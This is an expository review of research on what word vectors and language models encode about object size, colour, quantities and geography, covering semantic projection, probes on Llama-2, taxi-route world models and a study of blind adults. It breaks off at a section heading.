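Things of similar size or weight seldom appear together in text, unlike neighbouring cities or years. A program therefore has to rely on what writers say about each thing, and writers often leave out obvious properties.

### Ranking animals from small to large

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, ran a large test of ranking words on a line between two opposites, a method they call semantic projection. The formula is:

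size score = inner product of the word's vector with ("large" − "small")

The inner product is another name for the dot product, and the subtraction works number by number. Suppose "large" has the vector (5, 3) and "small" has (4, 1), so that the difference is (1, 2). Here are three animals, also with invented vectors:

| Animal | Vector | Product with "large" | Product with "small" | Size score |
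|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (3, 0) | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Horse | (2, 2) | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Whale | (0, 4) | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The size scores rank the animals correctly, but the products with "large" alone rank the whale last. "Large" and "small" have a cosine of 0.96 here, so a high product with "large" is weak evidence that an animal goes with "large" rather than "small". Real vectors behave similarly. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.47 for the full method.

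The study used GloVe vectors built from 42 billion words of web text. To avoid relying on a single pair of opposites, it used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences between the vectors at opposite ends. It covered nine categories of things, including animals, clothing and cities, and 17 features, including size, danger and cost. Not every feature suits every category, so it tested 52 pairings. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items on a sliding scale.

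The correlation with the average ratings was above 0.5 for 25 of the 52 pairings. In 32 pairings, both the correlation and the share of items in the right order were statistically significant. The results varied widely:

| Pairing | Correlation | Pairs of items in the same order as the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Mythological creatures by size | 0.70 | 76% |
| Animals by size | 0.67 | 74% |
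| US states by size | 0.35 | 58% |
| Cities by size | 0.14 | 56% |
| Animals by weight | 0.07 | 51% |
| Cities by cost | −0.16 | 47% |

Guessing would order about half the pairs correctly. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, because the average ratings from two halves of a group typically correlated at 0.94.

The method ranked animals well by size but very poorly by weight, although large animals are generally heavy. The vectors therefore contained enough information for a rough ranking by weight, but the line for weight did not capture it. This may be because "heavy" also describes rain and traffic, and "light" has even more uses.

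Another likely cause of the poor result for cities is that GloVe's word vectors may not record how often a word appears. Writers name large cities more often, which is a clue to their size, but GloVe can store this frequency in a separate number for each word, called a bias term.

The ratings are also opinions, not measurements. Mythological creatures such as dragons don't exist, so their sizes in both the ratings and the vectors must come from invented stories and pictures. The correlation of 0.70 shows that the method recovers what people say about things, whether or not it is true.

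To test whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, produced the good results, Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful pairings. The typical correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, so some of the fall was to be expected. The remaining correlation shows that the vectors also contain information about things of middling size.

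### The same scales in language models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to the activations of large language models. They projected 360 words onto 32 scales, such as soft to hard, and found that the results correlated highly with human ratings. When they moved a word along one scale inside the model, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also shifted, and the shift was larger for scales that pointed in a similar direction.

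The scales overlap a great deal. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied the vectors at the bottom of language models and found that a word's positions on many scales mostly follow from three numbers. Grand and colleagues had reported that their scales were nearly at right angles on average, with a mean cosine of 0.095, but strong positive and negative values can cancel out to give an average close to zero.

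This overlap makes a good size ranking harder to interpret. If three numbers largely determine where "elephant" falls on every scale, its high score for size may partly reflect a general impression of power. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that people's ratings have the same overlap, so agreement with ratings can't separate size from the general impression. Comparing the scores with measurements in metres and kilograms would be a better test.

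### From order to amounts

Writers state some measurements in product listings, sports reports and encyclopedias. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues collected them from billions of English web pages for *How Large Are Lions?* (2019). Their program looked for numbers followed by a unit, converted each measurement to a standard unit, and assigned it to the nouns, verbs and adjectives nearby. It skipped sentences containing words like "not", but didn't check which of the nearby words the measurement described. The resulting dataset covers more than 350,000 pairs of a term and a type of measurement, each with over 1,000 examples.

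Collecting measurements from text gets around part of the problem of omission. Nobody has to write that a lion is heavier than a wolf if one writer gives the weight of a lion and another the weight of a wolf. On an existing set of 486 pairs of physical objects, comparing the collected measurements gave the correct larger object 88 per cent of the time. On a new and harder set of comparisons, which also included speeds and weights, it gave the correct answer only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

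The amounts were rough. Elazar and colleagues took the median amount for each thing, widened it to the powers of ten on either side, and asked people whether the range was typical. For cars, a median of 99.7 km/h became a range of 10 to 100 km/h. Even with this leeway, the raters accepted only 69 per cent of the ranges overall, and 61 per cent of those for weight.

Some of the errors come from what people choose to measure. Alfalfa's estimated weight was in tons because writers discuss harvests rather than single plants. The average temperature for Turkey was 58.8°C, which Elazar and colleagues attribute to people exaggerating heat or mentioning it when it is unusual. Other errors come from mistaking what a number refers to. For example, nine miles was recorded as a length for Everest because a sentence described seeing it from nine miles away.

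Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, used this collection to test whether word vectors contain amounts. They divided each kind of measurement into 12 logarithmic steps, so that going up a step multiplies the amount by a fixed factor. A linear probe then had to pick the step where most of an object's measurements fell. The table shows how often it was right with word2vec vectors and with activations from two early language models, ELMo and BERT:

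| Source of the prediction | Mass | Length | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every object | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| word2vec | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| BERT | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| ELMo | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Rough ceiling | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The ceiling is the score from drawing a step at random from the object's own collected measurements. The language models got about halfway to it, and word2vec got much less far. Zhang and colleagues conclude that context during training helps, but the three models also learned from different collections of text, which may account for some of the difference in their scores.

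A high score here wouldn't necessarily mean that a probe's predictions matched real weights, because the "true" answers came from the web collection. A probe that put alfalfa in the step for tons would count as correct. When Zhang and colleagues tested their probes on comparisons that people had labelled, such as whether a person is heavier than a fox, a word2vec probe scored 74 per cent and the collected measurements scored 77 per cent. Static vectors therefore did nearly as well as stated figures at deciding which of two things is greater, although they were poor at predicting the figures.

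Both studies are dated, since BERT and ELMo came out in 2018 and researchers can now ask a current model directly how much a lion weighs. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026), a paper on estimating mass with models that take both images and text, points out that existing benchmarks of physical understanding still mostly ask for comparisons instead of amounts. For some purposes a comparison isn't enough. A robot, for example, needs to know roughly how heavy a cup is to choose how hard to grip it.

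### Why bananas are green in print

Reporting bias follows from how people normally converse. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme measured the bias in 2013 by counting short word sequences. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that they found it especially relevant to text from the internet.

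Colour is convenient to study because people can say what colour things usually are. Paik and colleagues found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. People expect bananas to be yellow, so writers need to mention the colour only when it is different.

To see how far this goes, they asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They then counted how often a colour word came directly before the object's name in the books, and had three families of text-only language models fill the gap in sentences such as "Most bananas are __". The last two columns of the table are average rank correlations:

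| Objects | Names with a colour word in front | Models' answers and people's ratings | Models' answers and book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour, such as carrots | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Several typical colours, such as apples | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour, such as cars | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Writers named the colour of a car more than three times as often as the colour of a carrot, which is clear evidence of reporting bias. The models' answers also matched the books more closely than they matched people's experience, as we would expect if the models had learned the bias.

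Paik and colleagues also say, on weaker evidence, that the models struggle most with objects of a single colour and that reporting bias inherently limits training on text. The models' agreement with people differs by only 0.03 between carrots and cars, while the typical spread from one object to the next is over 0.20. And the book counts miss sentences that name the colour after the object, such as "the banana turned yellow".

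The models had learned more about colour than their answers showed. Paik and colleagues trained a small network to predict colours from the activations of RoBERTa, one of the text-only models. The average correlation on new objects was 0.55, higher than RoBERTa achieved by filling in missing words. A model trained on both text and images reached 0.64. Both figures depend on 311 objects with human labels, so part of the improvement may come from learning how people use the rating scale.

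### Colour words keep roughly the right neighbours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether the vectors for colour words are arranged the way people see colours. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. For each of 18 common colour words, they averaged the samples given that name to place the word in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

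They then made one table of similarities between the colour words' vectors and another of similarities between the colours themselves, and used Kendall's tau to compare the order of the entries in the two tables. fastText vectors scored 0.23, which means that a comparison such as whether red is closer to orange than to blue comes out the same way in text and in perception about 62 per cent of the time. Vectors of pointwise mutual information scored between 0.11 and 0.17, and only the highest score in that range was significant.

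Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models do markedly better than simple methods such as fastText, but the scores support this only weakly. With sentences from the web as context, BERT scored 0.26 in its best layer and 0.20 on average across layers, and fastText's score falls between the two.

They also report scores of 0.70 to 0.78, after subtracting the score for scrambled labels, for linear probes that predict a sample's position in the colour space. The probe's input for each sample was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people gave it, so samples that share a name, which look alike, already had similar inputs. Even random vectors for the 18 words would probably have done well on this test, so the similarity tables are better evidence.

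Words for warm colours, such as orange and yellow, matched perception more closely than words for cool ones. The match was also closer for words that describe many different nouns, and weaker for words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

That last result helps explain how text can be wrong about bananas and still roughly right about colours. Paik and colleagues tested whether text shows an object's usual colour, which depends on how often writers mention the object in each colour. Abdou and colleagues tested whether text shows which colours resemble each other, and it may do so simply because writers use similar colours to describe similar things. Bananas ripen from green through yellow to brown, so writers who mention mostly green ones misrepresent the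 average banana but still use "green" and "yellow" for the same fruit. Leaves, flames and hair also tend to vary between neighbouring colours. Vectors for colour words, built from thousands of such nouns, can therefore place similar colours near each other even if writers misreport the usual colour of many objects.

### Comparing without using the figures

Asking a language model which of two things is larger may not show whether it can state their sizes correctly. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found that models often answer such questions without relying on the figures they give when asked for each quantity. They asked ten open models for quantities such as the lengths of rivers and the heights of buildings, and separately asked which of two items had the higher or lower value. Ranking the items by a model's own figures gave the right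 answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them directly.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Lehmann and colleagues took the most confident of three answers for the figures but averaged over 12 versions of the question for the comparisons. But this difference in method doesn't easily explain why two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gave better figures than some much larger models yet did worse at comparing.

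Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that the models might have used instead:

- the order of the two names in the question
- how famous each thing is, judged by views of pages about it
- how strongly its word vector leans towards words like "longest" rather than "shortest"

Fame and word associations often point to the right answer. People write a lot about Mount Everest, for example, because it is so high. To separate the effect of these cues from that of the figures, the researchers selected questions so that each cue was right half the time and every combination of right and wrong cues was equally common. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong. If a model scored 60 per cent when the famous thing was larger and 50 per cent when it was smaller, the ratio would be 1.2.

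Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. One of the smallest models was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger thing came in the model's preferred position, a ratio of almost 2. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. The models' own figures mattered more as models grew, with a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest.

Larger models were also more selective, relying on their figures when the two values were far apart or the figures were accurate. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't remove the inconsistency. In some cases the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce figures to fit it. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in today's leading models is uncertain.

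Comparing quantities can be difficult for language models even when the question gives both figures. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. According to its title, models use separate rules of thumb for the numbers and the units, although converting both quantities to the same unit would give the answer.

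A wrong comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned how large things are, since it may still give the right figures when asked for them. A right answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have picked the more famous of two mountains, which is often the higher one. The word-association cue is itself a semantic projection. Grand and colleagues count this pattern as knowledge recovered from text, while Lehmann and colleagues treat it as a way of answering without the figures. Comparisons that test whether a model has learned amounts need pairs in which fame and typical adjectives favour the wrong answer as often as the right one, with each pair presented in both orders. Asking for the amounts directly and checking them against measurements avoids most of these problems, although a model may have memorised the figure for a famous mountain from an encyclopedia.

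## Do language models hold a map, or only know which country a place is in?

A linear probe can read the rough latitude and longitude of a city from a language model's activations. The model may have something like a map, in which Memphis has a position relative to other places. Or it may only associate Memphis with the United States, and the probe supplies the coordinates because it learned in training where American places are. Either would produce a high R², and people who disagree about which is right are mostly interpreting the same data.

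### Probes on Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They ran names through the models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name. The table gives R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 and 70 billion parameters:

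| Names | Number | Probe predicts | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
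| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. Asking about the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models have learned more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and possess basic ingredients of a world model, an internal representation of how the world is arranged. They only conjecture that these ingredients belong to a fuller model that Llama-2 uses to make predictions.

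They also describe the main objection to their own result. A model could have a separate feature for each country, which is on when a place belongs to that country. A probe could multiply each feature by the country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The probe would score well even though the model contained no geometry.

### What averaged word vectors achieve

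Barenholtz reran the analysis of world places and historical figures with static vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. To see what a probe could be using, he looked for words whose similarity to place names rises or falls with longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to American universities and cities such as "purdue" and "anaheim". A probe can add up many such clues to estimate longitude, even though none of these words specifies one.

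Averaging handles some names badly. Gurnee and Tegmark's list includes "Iowa's Dallas County", and the vector for "Dallas" presumably reflects mostly the city in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article and so doesn't confuse places that share a name. On the places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

| Source | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
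|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,450 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,190 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 760 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors matched Pythia's R² on places and came within 0.02 of Llama-2's on year of death, a gap too small to be reliable. But Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors. Because R² squares the errors, Pythia must make some very large mistakes that cancel out this advantage. Llama-2 is better on both R² and typical error.

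Barenholtz concedes that the comparison was uneven. The article vectors came with each place already identified, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which Dallas is meant. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the data. He presents them as proof that fixed associations can contain this much information, and he doesn't claim that language models lack a map.

### How much the right country is worth

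To find out how far country membership alone could go, Barenholtz built a predictor that receives the true country of each place and always guesses the average position of that country's places in the training data. An example with two invented countries shows why this does so well. The first has towns at 66 and 60 degrees north, and the second has towns at 44 and 38:

| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | R² | Correlation within countries |
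|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True latitude | 66 | 60 | 44 | 38 | | |
| Country average | 63 | 63 | 41 | 41 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Miniature map | 60 | 54 | 50 | 44 | 0.72 | 1 |

The country average gives every town in a country the same latitude, yet its R² is 0.93 because most of the variation in latitude is between the two countries. The miniature map has the correct distance and direction between towns in the same country, but its R² is only 0.72 because it puts the two countries too close together. The last column gives the correlation that remains after subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted latitudes.

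On the real data, predicting the country average gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model reached. Knowing only the century of a person's death gave an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the deaths span nearly 3,000 years. A high worldwide R² therefore can't show that a model has a map, although a model with a perfect map would also have a high R².

Within countries, the correlation for Llama-2-7B was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for averaged GloVe vectors. Within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language model does better mostly because it assigns places to the right country and people to the right century, as one would expect from richer word associations.

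He supports this by replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for all places in the same true country. This removes all of the probe's information about positions within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. But the replacement also uses the true country to correct places that the probe had put on the wrong continent, and the gain from those corrections can hide the loss of real detail.

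Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2 has more information about position within countries than the low correlations imply. He removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. Its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably missed this information because about 96 per cent of the variation in the coordinates it was fitted to predict was between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains some information about position within countries that a linear formula can't get from these word vectors.

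Gurnee and Tegmark's list of American places, which Barenholtz didn't analyse, also suggests that language models encode more than which country a place is in. Every place on the list is in the same country, but a probe on the largest Llama-2 still reached an R² of 0.86. However, a probe could do well even if the model encoded only each place's state, by putting the place at the state's centre. A similar argument could be made about the five boroughs of New York, where the R² was only 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that low score to the obscurity of most of the places.

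As the groups get smaller, a list of which group each place belongs to becomes more like a coarse map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves suspect that models use something similar, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a mixture of the nearest ones. The disagreement is then about whether the model represents how the groups are arranged. It might contain the fact that Tennessee lies between Kentucky and Alabama, or it might contain only three labels, with the probe adding the layout.

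### Holding out countries and continents

Holding out whole countries when training a probe should help here, because the probe can't have learned the position of a country missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time and measured what they call the proximity error. For Memphis, for example, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Memphis than Memphis's own predicted position is. The best possible score is 0, and random predictions score 0.5.

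For the largest Llama-2, the average error rose from 0.07 when the country was in the training data to 0.16 when it was held out. The probe tended to put a held-out country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Holding out a century hardly changed the error for historical figures (0.115 against 0.119), but holding out a New York borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call the country result weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, because a model that encoded only which larger region a place belongs to could also produce it. For example, writers describe Belgian towns in much the same words as French and Dutch ones, so a probe trained without Belgian towns may still place them near France and the Netherlands.

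Barenholtz removed those neighbours too by holding out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

This is weaker evidence against a map than it looks. A probe fitted without the Americas has few examples at those longitudes, so it has to extrapolate. Longitude is also circular. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) point out in *More than Correlation* that 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west are the same line in the Pacific, although an ordinary probe treats them as opposite extremes. A linear probe could also give wrong positions outside the region where it was fitted if the activations follow a curve, like the one the wave theory predicts for dates.

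A probe can avoid the break in longitude in the Pacific by predicting a point on a globe. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) predicted three coordinates per landmark from the activations of Llama-3-8B, with an average error of 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth. However, he had first dropped about 7,000 of 40,000 landmarks because the model gave the wrong country for them. If the map comes from country membership, the probe would have misplaced those landmarks most badly. Feuerstein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 that they take as a sign that a text-embedding model may represent longitude as a loop, but neither their test nor jacob_drori's held out a continent.

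Language models did outperform static vectors on time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero. A score of 0.19 is poor, but it means something in the activations carries over to periods the probe wasn't trained on.

### Editing a model's sense of place

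Barenholtz says his comparison can't show whether a model uses the information a probe extracts from it. He says further evidence can come from changing a model's activations and observing what it does.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. One neuron in Llama-2-7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous work. They also switched off neurons related to place. Without one of these, the model got worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna among the tallest active volcanoes on the continent. Llama-2 evidently uses this neuron, but to predict "Europe" it would need only a feature that marks places as European, not a position on a map.

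Chen and colleagues used a probe to adjust the activations for a city in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so that the probe's estimate of the city's location moved either closer to the true location or further away. The model then completed a sentence saying which country the city is in. Moving the estimate closer raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550, while moving it further away reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

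Chen and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model already doing about as well as it could. But a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a model. They report a comparison with random changes only for a separate test, in which a classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires in that test, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer. Both tests measured only the country, so neither could show whether the model holds a map or only knows which country a place is in.

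In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions stated in the prompt, such as a cup above a table. They found directions in the activations of a small Llama model that correspond to words such as "above" and "left". Adding one of these directions made the model give the corresponding answer in 74 per cent of cases, ranging from 100 per cent for "above" to 5 per cent for "behind". But the expected answer was the word itself, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. A stronger test would ask about something that follows from the cup's new position, such as what would happen if the table were lifted.

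### Maps learned from taxi rides

The clearest evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a map comes from models trained on something other than prose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models on the moves of Othello, a board game, without showing them a board. They could use a probe to read the positions of the pieces from a model's activations, and editing the activations to represent a different position changed the moves the model predicted.

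Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, warn that legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

Researchers trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The pick-up and drop-off points came from real taxi records, and the routes between them were shortest paths, shortest paths with random variations in distance, or random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

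Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model accepted the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, as it should if it tracks the taxi's location. The models often failed. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions and crossed above others. A map drawn from correct routes, with ordinary transcription errors added at the same rate as the model's mistakes, was much less distorted. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

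Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and found an accurate map in the one trained on random walks. They could identify the current intersection from that model's activations, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.99. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to its destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

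Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the way the model packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, where they overlap. On long journeys far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can overpower it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

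The models trained on shortest paths were different. This table combines both papers, with detours that replace one turn in ten by the legal turn the model considers least likely:

| Training routes | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 6% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | 96% | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

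All three models produce valid routes on ordinary journeys, but only the one trained on random walks formed a good internal map. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict them with little information about the streets they avoid. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not.

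Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar activations, and that this grouping was stronger than grouping by distance. So a model can sort places into useful categories and still have an accurate map. Finding that Llama-2 groups places by country therefore doesn't rule out a map in the same activations. But the success of the random-walk model doesn't show that ordinary text produces a map, because every step in the taxi data follows the street plan, while newspapers mention Memphis for many different reasons.

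### Larger models and neglected regions

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran the probes for world places on many more models. R² rose steadily with size in every family they tried, and even tiny models gave a recognisable world map. Larger models also supply more numbers to the probe, so to check whether this explained the higher scores, they lengthened the activations by repeating them. This made the scores slightly worse, which suggests that size helps for other reasons.

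Larger models made smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were still largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. The errors also became more unequal between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In this relative sense, larger models are more biased. For example, if the errors in two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, both are smaller, but the larger error is now four times the smaller one instead of twice.

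Locations were easier to recover in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, although the link was weak. The population of a place made no difference. This shows that the information depends on how much people write about a country, but a model could use that text to learn either which country a place is in or where it is on a map.

Researchers can also ask a model about positions without fitting a probe. In a 2025 experiment, language models received one pair of coordinates at a time and had to say whether the point was on land or water. The smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, answered "land" for every point. Plotted on a map, the answers from a model with 7 billion parameters formed smooth blobs roughly where the continents are, and those from some of the largest models formed recognisable coastlines.

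This test didn't train a probe on labels from an atlas, so the geometry can't have come from a probe. The smooth edges also suggest that the smaller models weren't just recalling individual points. But web pages often give a town's coordinates beside its name, and a model could learn from them which ranges of numbers correspond to land. The test also uses no place names, so a model could pass it without connecting "Memphis" to any position. Some of the larger models had also been trained on images.

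A newer experiment separates recall from generalisation. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used descriptions from Airbnb listings to train three recent open models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe a location in Los Angeles or London from its coordinates. They then tested the models on locations from the training data and on regions withheld from it.

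Coordinates written as text worked best for locations the models had seen. In the withheld regions, the models did better with an input that gives nearby points similar numbers. One reason is that nearby coordinates can look different when written out. For example, 33.99 and 34.01 are almost the same latitude but share few digits. The experiment suggests that these models generalise better across a city when the input supplies the geometry than when they must infer it from digits.

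Before this training, two of the three models' descriptions of the locations scored lower on accuracy than descriptions drawn at random from the listings. Chu and colleagues infer that the models had little information about either city. But they scored the answers by similarity to real listings, and a random listing has the right style even when it describes the wrong neighbourhood. The models may therefore have scored lower because of their style as well as their geography.

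### A test that would separate the two explanations

Barenholtz asks for tests in which a place's position conflicts with the words associated with it. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is a natural example, because its people speak French and pay in euros but live in South America. If a model relied only on associations like the French language and the euro, a probe should place Cayenne too close to France. But text about Cayenne also mentions Suriname and the Amazon, so a correct prediction would be only weak evidence that the model holds a map.

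Researchers could run a cleaner test with invented towns. They could write text in which each sentence gives the distance and direction between two towns, and assign languages, currencies and foods at random so that they reveal nothing about location. They would leave out some pairs, chosen regardless of distance, and mention all the others equally often. Avery and colleagues found that standard word-vector methods recover almost nothing from such balanced text. If a language model trained on this text could give the direction between two towns that no sentence had compared, it would have combined the statements into a layout. This would show that a language model can build a map from text, but not that Llama-2 had already built one from ordinary writing.

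To test whether a language model holds a map or only knows which country a place is in, researchers would need to edit a real city's position without changing its country, and then ask about something other than the country. They could move Memphis north in the model's activations, almost to the Canadian border, and ask for its direction and distance from dozens of American cities. If the model's answers come from a map, they should all change to fit the new position, with Chicago now south of Memphis. If the model knows only that Memphis is in the United States, it has no position within the country to edit, so the answers should stay the same or change without fitting any single location.

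## What sight and touch add to language

Most people learn latitudes and dates from words and maps. They learn colours, textures and smells through the senses, so these are a better test of the claim that some knowledge can't come from text. Researchers have tested that claim on people born blind and on language models trained with and without images.

### What blind people know about animals

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might say so and still think "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used the answers of another 35 sighted people as a reference. Participants read animal names on cards, in print or Braille.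 They put 13 animals in order of size, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

On average, sighted and blind participants ordered the animals by size almost identically, but individuals varied. Sighted participants agreed with the reference ordering 81 per cent of the time and blind participants 50 per cent. Most people in both groups put elephants above rhinos (19 of 20 sighted, 15 of 20 blind), but only the sighted consistently put bears above cows.

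The table shows how closely the piles matched. The last two columns give the average correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group:

| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Sighted individuals | Blind individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted participants differed most on colour, although colour was the easiest property to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles briefly and consistently ("black and white"), while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that swans are birds can infer that they have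 wings and feathers, but not that they are white.

The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. More blind than sighted participants (55 against 20 per cent) correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

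### Whether word statistics could have taught them

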